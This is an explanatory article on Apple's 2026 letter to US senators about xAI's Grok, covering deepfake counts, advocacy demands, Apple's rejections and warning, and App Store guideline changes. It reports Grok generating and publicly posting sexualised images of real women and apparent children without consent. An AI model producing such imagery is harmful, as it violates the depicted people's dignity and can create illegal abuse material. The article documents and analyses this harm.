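# Apple's 2026 letter to US senators about Grok and sexual deepfakes

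## What did Grok do in January 2026, and what did the senators ask of Apple?

On 30 January 2026 Apple wrote to three US senators who had asked it to remove two of Elon Musk's apps, X and Grok, from the App Store. The senators had complained that people were using Grok to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Apple did not publish its reply, which became public in April when NBC News obtained a copy. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), the main disclosure was that Apple had privately warned Musk's company in January that it would remove the Grok app unless the company stopped the images.

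Grok is a chatbot that also makes and edits pictures. Its developer is xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, which also owned X (formerly Twitter) in January 2026. xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, the following month. People could use Grok inside X, where it has its own public account, or through the separate Grok app and website. iPhone owners get both X and the Grok app from Apple's App Store. Apple checks apps and updates before they appear there, a process it calls App Review, and can later remove an app to prevent new downloads.

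A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI that sexualises a real person without their consent. Lawyers and campaigners often use the wider term nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes genuine photographs shared against the subject's wishes. A nudify app is an app that can undress people in photographs or place them in sexual scenes. If the subject is a child, the result may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to host and distribute in many countries.

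### How the images spread

xAI had offered a way to make sexual images for months before the scandal. In 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, a generator of pictures and videos with a "spicy mode" that, as Fortune (2026) explained, can produce adult content. The new element in late December was the editing of existing photographs on X. Musk encouraged people to try the editing feature on 24 December, according to The Progressive's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), and on 31 December he posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

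Requests rose sharply after those posts. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images on X between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Users needed no technical skill to alter a photograph with Grok. They sent a short request to its account on X, pointing it to the photograph, and the chatbot posted the altered version as a public reply. In most of the images that drew attention on X, Grok put women into bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing, or into sexual poses, but did not show them fully nude. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and Conger and colleagues found that others appeared to be ordinary users of the site. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised picture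 of herself, demanding that Grok delete it and saying she had never given permission.

Nudify tools had existed for years. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, told the Times that no earlier tool had the distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform that Musk gave Grok.

Images that users make in the Grok app or on its website, unlike Grok's public images on X, are private unless the user shares a link, so outsiders could see very few of them. Those they could see were worse than the material on X. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* described an archive of about 1,200 links to Grok Imagine output, of which around 800 still held pictures or video. These included fully nude and sometimes violent sexual scenes, and sexual videos of real celebrities. Apple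 distributed both the X and Grok apps, but every large count of Grok's images covers only the public ones on X.

In its first official response, on 3 January, X held users responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the company threatened to suspend people who prompted Grok for illegal content and announced no changes to Grok. A few days later, xAI began to restrict the image tools on X, starting with non-paying users. By then several governments had condemned the platform or opened inquiries, and on 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok.

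### How many images, and of whom

Most accounts repeat CCDH's estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, sorted the sample with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the arithmetic. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which gives 3,002,712 for the whole period. It judged that 101 of them showed children, which gives 23,338.

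The first number has little sampling error, since in a random draw of 20,000, chance moves a share of 65 percent by less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures, and chance alone would allow a true total from about 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting errors add further uncertainty. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that staff had manually reviewed the sample, which would catch some of the AI tool's mistakes (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*).

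The bigger difficulty is that CCDH's definition covered more than sexual deepfakes. It included photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, but also of anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A beach scene with an invented swimmer would count. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture that Grok had made up, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. Nor could it tell whether the original was already sexualised or whether the subject had agreed. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that CCDH gave no figure for images made without consent. The number of sexual deepfakes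 among the estimated three million sexualised images is almost certainly smaller, but nobody has established by how much.

The figure also doesn't show how many victims there were, because one person can appear in hundreds of images and a single image can show several people. For a sense of how much the two counts can differ, Conger and colleagues cited academic research on Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. Neither CCDH nor the Times estimated how many people Grok's images depicted.

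Separate analyses by other researchers found broadly similar proportions. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and had people check a selection. It conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The 1.8 million figure is well below CCDH's total, mainly because CCDH also counted men and children and used a broader definition.

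In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them. Women made up 81 percent of those people, which implies that over 40 percent of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's share. Bouchaud also judged that 2 percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but CCDH counted only sexualised images of people clearly under 18, while Bouchaud included young-looking people however they were dressed.

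The lack of consent is clearer in individual cases. In one case from CCDH's sample, a user had Grok edit a schoolgirl's selfie to show her in a bikini. That post was still live on X on 15 January, along with 29 percent of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had identified.

### The senators' letter of 9 January

On Friday 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Google's, Sundar Pichai. Google's Play Store distributes the same two apps to Android phones. CCDH had not yet published its estimate of 3 million, so the senators relied on press reports and on what anyone could see on X.

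The senators began with the companies' own rules. They cited Google's requirement that apps prohibit users from creating or distributing content that facilitates the abuse of children, or face immediate removal. Apple bars content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy", and the senators argued that any definition of those words must include sexualised images of children and women made without consent. They also cited Apple's ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic" material. The Google rule is specific to child abuse, whereas CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app* observed that Apple's terms "offensive" and "just plain creepy" give the company wide flexibility to act. That flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to prove that Apple was obliged to act.

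The senators wrote that there could be "no mistake about X's knowledge" of what users were doing, and they called its response negligent at best. Grok was producing the images itself and posting them under its own name, and Musk had publicly reacted to the trend with laughing emojis. X therefore could not easily argue, as another large platform might, that some abuse always slips past its moderators.

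The senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until X had dealt with the violations, and to reply in writing by 23 January, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*. Removal would have stopped new downloads but would not have affected people who already had the apps or used Grok through a browser. The request had no legal force, because three senators cannot on their own compel a company to act.

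The letter contrasted Apple and Google's handling of Grok with their removal, some months earlier, of ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps that people used to report sightings of US immigration officers. The companies removed those apps after the Trump administration said they put officers at risk. The senators wrote that the apps "were not creating or hosting harmful or illegal content" and that the companies had acted based on the administration's claims. Since a government complaint had been enough in that case, the senators saw no excuse for delay over Grok, whose images were publicly visible.

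The senators' last argument concerned Apple's and Google's commercial interests. Both companies face lawsuits and proposed laws that would loosen their control over how people get apps and pay for things inside them. In court and before legislators, they have argued in part that a store with a gatekeeper is safer than letting people download software directly to their phones. The senators warned that inaction over X would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine that claim. Apple's opponents could be expected to bring up the case, since it was famous and involved two well-known apps. One enforcement failure would not by itself defeat the companies' defence, however, because a store can be safer on average and still handle one case badly.

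The senators gave two different figures for images of children. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, refers to "more than 70 sexualized images of children" that the Grok app had reportedly created since August. The count in the letter itself is for an archive that researchers had identified, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google* (2026). Both figures probably come from the archive that WIRED described two days earlier. AI Forensics had judged that almost a tenth of its roughly 800 surviving items, or a little under 80, showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. Either way, both figures count material that happened to survive from the Grok app and website over about five months. They cannot be added to or compared with CCDH's 23,338, which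 is an estimate for public images on X over 11 days.

### The campaign groups, and Apple's silence

On 14 January a coalition of 28 organisations separately demanded, in open letters to Cook and Pichai, that X and the Grok app be removed from their app stores because Grok was built into both. The backers included the feminist group UltraViolet, the National Organization for Women, the liberal group MoveOn and ParentsTogether Action, according to Reuters' *Women's Groups Urge Removal of X and Grok from App Stores* (2026). In the letter to Cook, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), the groups told Apple that Grok's output was both a criminal offence and a direct violation of the App Review Guidelines, Apple's published rules for apps.

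The groups went further than the senators. They called for a ban, while the senators had asked for removal until X fixed the problem. They also accused Apple and Google of making money from the abuse, a charge that had some merit once xAI had made image generation on X a feature for paying subscribers.

Their evidence on scale was less certain than their language. The accompanying press release, UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026), cited an estimate by the content-analysis firm Copyleaks of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. CCDH's total, published eight days later, works out at about 190 a minute, but CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Copyleaks was trying to count only nonconsensual ones. Even so, a gap that wide shows how little anyone outside xAI knew about the number of actual deepfakes.

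Apple did not respond to any of this in public. Reporters had been asking about it since at least 8 January, when Daring Fireball's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* (2026) shared a WIRED article that compared the images with both stores' rules. Some commentators attributed the silence to fear. Six Colors' *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok* (2026) quoted Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge, who called Cook and Pichai "spineless cowards who are terrified of Elon Musk". On 22 January, Engadget wrote that Apple and Google had ignored its repeated requests for comment and, as far as its reporter knew, had not publicly acknowledged the issue. X and Grok were still in the App Store. The senators' deadline was 23 January, and Apple's reply is dated a week after that.

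## What does Apple's letter say it did?

Apple told the senators that it had found both X and the Grok app in breach of its rules, rejected updates that did too little, and warned Grok's developer that it could remove the app. It had not removed either app. In their letter, quoted by MacTech, the senators had called for Apple to remove the apps at least temporarily while the companies investigated. According to Digital Policy Alert, they had also asked for a written explanation of how Apple evaluated the apps under its existing policies. Apple sent an explanation a week after the deadline.

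The reply then stayed private for more than ten weeks. As iDrop News noted in *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, neither company and none of the senators had shared any response before NBC News obtained Apple's. The reports on the letter do not name NBC's source. NBC's article is behind a paywall, so much of what circulates about the letter comes from technology sites that quoted parts of it and summarised the rest. These sites disagree on several points, including how many times Apple rejected Grok.

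### The sequence

The fullest quotation appears in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Together with other accounts that follow NBC closely, it gives this order of events:

1. Apple received complaints and saw news coverage of what people were doing with Grok.
2. Apple contacted the teams behind both X and Grok.
3. Apple found both apps in violation of its guidelines. The accounts leave open whether it reached this finding before or after it first contacted the teams.
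4. Apple told the developers to produce a moderation plan, meaning an account of how they would prevent and remove prohibited content.
5. Musk's company sent App Review a first submission (the term for any new app or update that a developer sends in for checking). Apple rejected it as insufficient.
6. The developers sent in revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok "remained out of compliance". It rejected the Grok submission and warned the developer that it could remove the app without further changes.
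7. The developer made more changes to Grok, after what Apple called "further engagement".
8. Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved its latest submission.

Steps 1 to 5 rest on NBC's paraphrase of the letter, and steps 6 to 8 on Apple's own words.

When Apple rejects a new version of an app, the version already in the store can stay there. MacDailyNews pointed out in *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) that Apple never took Grok down. While the two sides negotiated, iPhone owners could keep downloading an app that Apple had already found in violation of its rules.

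The contents of the moderation plan are unknown. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reported that xAI had promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. Other sites say xAI publicly announced very similar measures in January, and they only infer a link with Apple's demands. heise online may have combined the plan with those public changes. The quoted passages also don't identify the guideline that the apps broke.

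### Apple's words and NBC's words

Press reports quote two unbroken passages from the letter. The first begins "Apple reviewed the next submissions made by the developers" and covers the decision on X, the rejection of Grok and the warning. The second begins "Following further engagement and changes by the Grok developer" and covers the approval. 9to5Mac and MacTech print an ellipsis between the two passages, so Apple may have written more about what happened between the warning and the approval.

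NBC, not Apple, almost certainly wrote the sentence describing the earlier part of the story, in which Apple "contacted the teams behind both X and Grok after it received complaints". 9to5Mac credits the statement to NBC's report, while iDrop News quotes it as Apple's own words to the senators. The sentence refers to Apple as "it", whereas Apple wrote "we rejected" and "we determined". It also mentions "the scandal", a word that a reporter is much more likely to use than Apple's staff. The difference matters because this sentence is the only evidence of what prompted Apple to act, and a paraphrase may have dropped details, such as whether the complaints came from users, campaigners or the senators themselves.

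It is less clear who wrote another much-repeated phrase, that the "changes didn't go far enough". 9to5Mac puts it in quotation marks without naming a speaker. MacRumors attributes it to the letter. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* presents it as what Apple told the developer when it rejected the first submission. The phrase is more informal than the two quoted passages, which suggests it is a journalist's summary, but Apple could have used it. All three articles say Apple rejected the first submission because it did too little.

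Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* is similarly confusing because it introduces the quoted passages as "follow-up messages", which a reader could take for messages that Apple sent to xAI in January. The passages come from Apple's letter to the senators, so they are Apple's later description of its dealings with xAI. None of these reports includes Apple's actual messages to the developer.

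Apple's wording was also milder than the news coverage. NBC reported in its opening sentence, which Social Media Today reproduced, that Apple had "privately" threatened to remove Grok, and MacRumors wrote that Apple had warned it would do so. In the letter, Apple said it had told the developer to make additional changes "or the app could be removed from the App Store". Calling this a threat is fair, since Apple controls the store, but Apple did not commit to removing the app, and the quoted text sets no deadline.

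Apple also qualified its verdicts on the two apps. It wrote that X had "substantially" resolved its violations, so some may have remained. It wrote only that Grok had "substantially improved", a comparison with a version Apple had just rejected. Leeman went further, writing that Grok ended up "in compliance". Apple presumably thought the app good enough to approve, but in the quoted passages it did not say that Grok now met the rules. NBC's reporters found in April that Grok was still making some sexualised images of real people.

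### One rejection or two

Several widely read accounts describe a single rejection. MacRumors reports that Apple rejected an initial fix and warned of removal at the same time. MacDailyNews omits the earlier submission and starts with the round in which X passed and Grok failed. AppleInsider's *Grok nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes almost led to an App Store ban* also mentions only one rejected update, and credits the story to CNBC instead of NBC. The Next Web describes both rejections under the subheading "Only a second submission passed".

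Other accounts treat the two rejections as separate, including those from 9to5Mac, PhoneArena (*Apple secretly threatened to ban Grok from the App Store*) and Milan (2026, *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*). Apple's wording supports this reading. Apple wrote that it had reviewed "the next submissions", so at least one submission must have come before, and in every account that mentions an earlier one, Apple rejected it.

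Apple appears firmer if it rejected xAI's changes only once, because it would then have threatened removal the first time xAI fell short. The quoted text supports a different sequence, in which Apple found one attempt inadequate and raised the possibility of removal only after another attempt also failed.

Some sites report that Apple threatened removal much earlier. Vikhyat writes in *Apple told Grok to fix deepfake issues or risk App Store removal* that Apple warned of removal when it first asked for a plan. heise online describes an ultimatum to both companies to improve their moderation or be expelled. Apple may have given such a warning, but the only one in the quoted passages came after the second rejection and concerned Grok alone. Nothing in those passages indicates that Apple ever threatened to remove X, the app where the flood of public images had appeared.

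An Indian headline, Kanchwala's *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2026), wrongly names X as the offender. X was the app that had satisfied Apple, as the article itself correctly reports. The headline's present tense also suggests that the dispute was still under way in mid-April, but Apple had approved Grok at least ten weeks earlier.

The accounts also differ on who made the first submission. PhoneArena says xAI submitted an update to the Grok app, while 9to5Mac says X submitted it. Since xAI owned X, the difference may only be loose naming. Vikhyat also says the rejected update was for Grok. Milan writes that xAI submitted "an initial update" and does not name the app.

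If the update was for Grok, that app failed twice, and X may have passed on its first attempt. If it was for X, each app failed once, and Apple threatened to remove Grok after one failed submission. Apple's phrase "the next submissions made by the developers" fits either reading. Most of the sites take the update to be Grok's, so that is more likely, but their agreement is weak evidence because they all relied on the same NBC report.

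### What can be dated

The Next Web and Leeman both date the letter to 30 January. AppleInsider wrote that it became public on Tuesday (14 April), and other sites had reported it by the next day.

Apple had approved the improved Grok by 30 January, the date of the letter, so its contact with the developers, both rejections and the final changes had all happened by then. The surge in requests began at the end of December, so Apple's intervention probably took less than a month. Apple may have waited to reply until it could report that Grok had passed, which would explain why it missed the senators' deadline, but the reports give no reason for the delay.

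The reports give no date for Apple's first contact with the developers. Social Media Today guessed that Musk "must have got the call" in mid-January, based on when X changed course, but the quoted parts of the letter do not confirm this.

It is therefore unknown whether Apple acted before or after the senators wrote on 9 January. If it contacted the developers in early January, it was already enforcing its rules while the senators and much of the press believed it was doing nothing. The senators' letter may have been one reason it acted if it did so after 9 January. The complaints and news coverage mentioned in NBC's paraphrase don't settle the timing, because both began before the senators wrote and continued afterwards.

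The missing date also weakens MacRumors' claim that Apple was "the instigator" of the restrictions xAI introduced in January. xAI introduced the first limits early that month, when governments were also pressing it, so Apple could have instigated them only if it had contacted xAI by then. Apple's role in the later changes to the Grok app is much better supported, because Apple rejected one version and approved another after the developer altered it.

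### The response from X

X answered NBC's report with a short statement from its official account, which MacRumors and Kanchwala printed in full. The Next Web quoted part of it as something xAI had told NBC, so the company may have given NBC the same text. X wrote that "we strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from using the company's tools to undress real people. It listed xAI's safeguards as continuous monitoring of public usage, real-time analysis of attempts to evade the rules, frequent model updates, prompt filters, and unspecified "additional safeguards".

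The statement neither confirms nor disputes Apple's account, and does not mention Apple, the moderation plan, the rejected submissions or the warning. X and xAI may have had a legal reason for caution, since they were suing Apple at the time. Leeman reported that they accused Apple of unfairly dragging out its reviews of Grok, which Apple denies. The public still has only Apple's version of the sequence of events in January, and Apple was writing to senators who had accused it of failing to enforce its rules.

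The senators have given little sign of what they thought of Apple's letter. They wrote to Apple again on 18 November about nudify apps. The accompanying press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), refers to their earlier concerns about X and Grok "remaining available" but does not mention Apple's reply.

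X's wording was also narrower than the complaints against it. Most of January's images on X did not show full nudity, so a company could argue that many of them were not "explicit". Monitoring "public usage" applies more to X than to the Grok app, where images are private by default. Prompt filters and changes to the model could limit what people make in the app, but X does not say in the statement whether xAI monitors private use.

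## Which App Store rules applied, and what can Apple do to an app that breaks them?

Apple does not name a guideline in the quoted parts of its letter. Its published rules and its description of how it checks apps still narrow down what it could have objected to in January 2026 and what it could do about it.

### From submission to decision

Developers send apps and updates to Apple through a website called App Store Connect. Apple's *App Review*, a guide for developers, says the company reviews every submission and finishes 90 percent of reviews in less than 24 hours.

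To make the app easy to test, the developer must supply a working login, explain any feature a reviewer might miss, and keep the app's servers running during the review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), in the version dated 13 November, also require a specific description of each new feature, and Apple rejects generic ones. A reviewer who opens Grok therefore sees how the chatbot behaves on that day. Neither document explains how reviewers should test a chatbot, such as how many requests to try before deciding that it refuses the bad ones.

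When Apple rejects a submission, it sends the developer the details, including the guidelines at issue, so xAI presumably knows which ones Apple cited against Grok. The developer can reply, book a 30-minute video call with App Review, or fix the problem and resubmit. Over 40 percent of unresolved issues fall under one guideline, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information.

A developer that thinks Apple misunderstood its app or treated it unfairly can appeal to the App Review Board, which is part of Apple. The developer must give specific reasons why the app complies, and can appeal only once for each rejected submission. xAI could have appealed against a rejection of Grok, but the quoted parts of the letter do not mention an appeal.

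### Apple's sanctions, from mildest to most severe

The mildest step Apple can take is to contact the developer, which by itself changes nothing for users. Apple can do this while an app is already in the store, without waiting for an update. It also has a form for reporting apps that seem unsafe or seem to break its guidelines, which is one way complaints about Grok could have reached it.

Rejection blocks a submission, but an app already in the store can stay there. Apple may even publish a bug fix for a live app when the reviewer finds another violation, and let the developer address that violation in the next submission. Apple does not make this exception for legal or safety problems, so xAI probably could not have used it for sexual deepfakes.

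Apple also warns in its guidelines that reviews take longer for an app it has repeatedly rejected for the same violation. X and xAI complain in their lawsuit that Apple dragged out its reviews of Grok. Slow reviews could be unfair treatment, but they could also follow from this published rule if Apple kept rejecting Grok for the same violation.

Removing an app from the App Store stops new downloads. For some violations, Apple reserves the right to remove an app without notice.

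The most severe sanction is expulsion from the Apple Developer Program, the membership that lets a company publish on the App Store. An expelled developer loses every app on its account. In the November 2025 guidelines, Apple threatened expulsion for trying to trick the review process and for repeated manipulative or misleading behaviour, among other things. An expelled developer can ask to return by submitting a written statement of the improvements it plans to make. Apple may restore the account if it approves the plan and confirms that the developer has made the changes.

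Apple says it terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Apple may have begun to expel developers more freely. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, who wrote that in his time a separate fraud team handled expulsions for misleading behaviour, and only in cases of real fraud, such as payment fraud or fake ratings. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen App Review expel developers itself, with no apparent oversight. Shoemaker no longer works at Apple and is judging partly from a notice to one developer that named no app, date or screenshot.

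The quoted parts of Apple's letter do not mention expelling xAI.

### The rules in force in January 2026

The November 2025 guidelines appear to have applied throughout Apple's dealings with xAI, since the next known revision is dated 6 February, a week after the letter. They did not mention deepfakes, non-consensual intimate imagery or image generators, so Apple had to apply rules it had written mainly for bad content that developers put into an app or users post there.

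The senators quoted Guideline 1.1, Apple's rule on objectionable content, which bars content that is offensive, upsetting or "just plain creepy". Apple's first example under the rule, 1.1.1, comes closer to describing a sexual deepfake than the words the senators chose. It covers mean-spirited content, particularly where the app is likely to "humiliate, intimidate or harm a targeted individual or group", although Apple seems to have had commentary on religion, race and gender mostly in mind. Guideline 1.1 does not require nudity, so it can cover a picture of a real woman whom Grok has put into a bikini.

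Under the rule, apps should not "include" such content, but it is unclear whether that word covers pictures an app makes at a user's request. Grok contained no such picture when xAI submitted it, so a strict reading would not cover it. A reading loose enough to cover anything users make with an app would hold the developer of a drawing app responsible for whatever people drew. xAI has more responsibility for Grok's pictures than that developer has for users' drawings, because xAI's model makes the pictures and xAI decides which requests the model refuses.

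**Guideline 1.1.4** bans overtly sexual material, which Apple defines as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" that are meant to arouse. This definition fits the fully nude scenes and sexual videos that WIRED found among the output of the Grok app and website. A mode that can produce adult content is hard to reconcile with the rule, whoever the subject is. But most of the public images on X fall outside it because they did not show full nudity. Consent makes no difference under 1.1.4, so Apple can use the rule against pornography that everyone involved agreed to, but not against a less explicit image of someone who objected.

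**Guideline 1.2, on user-generated content.** Apps that carry users' content must have four things:

- a filter for objectionable material
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- the ability to block abusive users
- published contact details

These requirements suit X well, because requests and results were public there and X could filter, delete and block. They suit the separate Grok app much less well, because normally only the person who asked for an image sees it, so no other user can report it. Reporting and blocking protect an app's users from one another, but the woman in the picture may never have used Grok and may not know the image exists. Only the filter could do much good in the Grok app, and Apple described even that as a way to stop material "from being posted to the app".

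Guideline 1.2 also allows Apple to remove, without notice, apps that people end up using "primarily" for pornography or for the objectification of real people. Apple's example of objectification is "hot-or-not" voting, in which users rate people's looks. Digitally undressing someone against her will is plainly worse. But the word "primarily" makes the rule hard to apply here, because X is a social network and Grok also answers questions. CCDH's estimate of sexualised images on X is strong evidence of how people use the image tool, but not of how they use either app as a whole. Apple also allows some "incidental" adult content from web-based services if the developer hides it by default, an exception that suits a social network better than an image generator.

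Guideline 4.7 has received little attention but may fit Grok better than any of these. It covers software that an app offers but does not contain, including chatbots. The developer must provide a filter, a reporting mechanism and a way to block abusive users. The developer is also responsible for making sure the software follows all of the guidelines, which would answer the objection that xAI merely supplied a tool. Apple lists chatbots next to mini games and plug-ins, so it may have meant small extras inside a larger app, but the wording can cover Grok.

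Apple could also apply section 5 of the guidelines to sexualised images of children. Under that section, apps must obey the law wherever the developer offers them, and Apple promises to notify the authorities about apps it finds are facilitating the exploitation of children.

MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* treats guideline 1.2 as the rule behind Apple's threat to Grok. Apple's demand for a moderation plan also suggests this, since 1.2 is the guideline on moderation. Apple may still have cited several guidelines, or different ones for each app.

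Apple did not need a rule that fit exactly. In the introduction to the guidelines, it reserves the right to reject anything "over the line" and borrows a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", to explain where the line is. Shoemaker, who wrote the guidelines, says he kept them vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around precise wording. Grok was the sort of new case he had in mind. But Shoemaker also points out that vague rules only work if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong. Outsiders such as the senators never receive that explanation.

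### Why rejection is a weak sanction

Rejecting an update can delay an improvement, because the old version stays in use. If xAI had put new safeguards in the app's own code and Apple had rejected the update as insufficient, iPhone owners would still have had a version without those safeguards.

The larger problem is that Grok makes its pictures on xAI's servers, not on the phone. The app sends the user's request and any attached photograph to those servers, then displays the result. xAI can therefore change the model, its filters or who may use it without changing the app. xAI does not have to submit these changes to App Review, so App Review cannot approve or reject them.

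xAI could tighten Grok's filters overnight without waiting for Apple, or loosen them the day after Apple approved an update. The quoted parts of the letter do not show how much of what Apple reviewed was new code in the app and how much was a change on the servers. If the important changes were on the servers, Apple's January approval covered only how Grok behaved during the review and could not guarantee how it would behave in February.

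Two of the November 2025 rules relate to changes after approval, but neither fits well. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. Grok does not need to do this, because the phone can receive a picture without new code. Guideline 2.3.1(a) bans "hidden, dormant or undocumented features" and requires developers to describe product changes in their notes to the reviewer. But those notes accompany a submission, and a server-side change does not involve a submission. It is also doubtful whether a weaker filter counts as a feature.

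Tsai, a Mac developer who writes about the App Store, argues that App Review cannot prevent developers who set out to fool Apple from changing their apps after approval, and can only police the deception afterwards. Nobody has shown that xAI set out to fool Apple, but the same limit applies to honest developers, because reviewers cannot inspect later changes in advance.

App Review does not cover Grok's website. In its guidelines, Apple directs developers whose ideas don't suit the App Store to the web, noting that "there is always the open internet" and that it provides the Safari browser for it. In the European Union, developers can also distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store after a narrower Apple check called notarisation. Apple's November 2025 guidelines did not mark rules 1.1.4 or 1.2 as part of notarisation, so an app removed under those rules alone could in principle have returned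 to iPhones in the EU through another marketplace.

The threat of removal mattered because of these gaps. Rejection hurts a developer only if it wants to publish the new version. xAI could have left the old app in place and kept changing the service from its servers. Removal affects the app that people are currently downloading, so xAI would have lost new iPhone users for as long as it lasted. Apple can also base removal on what the service produces, wherever the computing happens, and not only on what the developer submits. Removal would not by itself have stopped the images, but it would have put commercial pressure on xAI, which was able to stop them.

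### The June 2026 wording

Apple revised guideline 1.2 on 8 June 2026, less than two months after its letter became public. The revision added four sentences on what happens when an app contains content that breaks the rules. The steps they describe closely resemble those Apple told the senators it had taken in January.

| Guideline 1.2 from June 2026 | Apple's dealings with X and Grok in January 2026 |
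|---|---|
| Developers must remove content that violates the guideline, their own terms or their community standards. | Apple found both apps in violation of its guidelines. |
| Apple will ask the developer to remove the content and to provide a plan for better compliance. | Apple told the developers to produce a moderation plan. |
| Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until the developer can show improvements. | Apple rejected inadequate updates and warned that it could remove Grok. The app stayed in the store, and Apple later approved an improved version. |
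| For egregious or repeated behaviour, Apple can immediately remove the app and expel the developer. | The quoted passages mention no such step. |

The June wording only partly matches the Grok case. Rejected updates were central to that case but do not appear in the June wording. The wording also describes an app that stays out of the store until its developer improves it, whereas Grok stayed in the store while xAI worked on it. Apple wrote only that it "may" remove an app, so it could handle the same case the same way today.

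The four sentences were new. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the June text with the previous version, dated 6 February, and marked all four as additions. A copy of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* from April 2026 also lacks them. The only change to guideline 1.2 in that copy since November was the addition of "random or anonymous chat" to the list of unwelcome uses. So the published guideline on moderation did not mention a moderation plan when Apple demanded one in January. The closest provision in the rules let an expelled developer submit a written plan to get its account back. Apple asked X and Grok for something similar at a much earlier stage.

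No source establishes that Grok caused the change. MacRumors mentions the threat to Grok in its report on the new wording but doesn't connect the two. Apple may have based the rule on its experience with xAI. It may equally have been asking developers for such plans before January and only published the practice in June.

### The October 2026 changes

Apple revised the guidelines again on 16 October, this time explicitly to address sexual deepfakes, after months of reports about nudify apps in its store. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) described the changes as meant to strengthen protection against harmful content and against developers who deceive reviewers.

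Guideline 1.2 now applies to apps that let people "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content", including "AI content creation apps", and lists NCII among the problems that such apps present. Vránová (2026), in *Apple zpřísnil pravidla App Storu kvůli intimním deepfakům*, explains that the older wording had become too narrow because an AI tool can now make an intimate picture from a single ordinary photograph, without anyone having to record or upload one.

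*Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compared Apple's announcement with the guideline and found that the announcement goes further. The announcement describes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-made images, as content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove". The guideline lists NCII among "particular challenges", followed by essentially the same four safeguards as before. Apple also added that developers who lack appropriate safeguards, or who fail to fix violations after notice, may be in breach of its Developer Code of Conduct. Developers who breach that code can lose their accounts. The June wording already allowed Apple to expel developers, but only for egregious or repeated behaviour.

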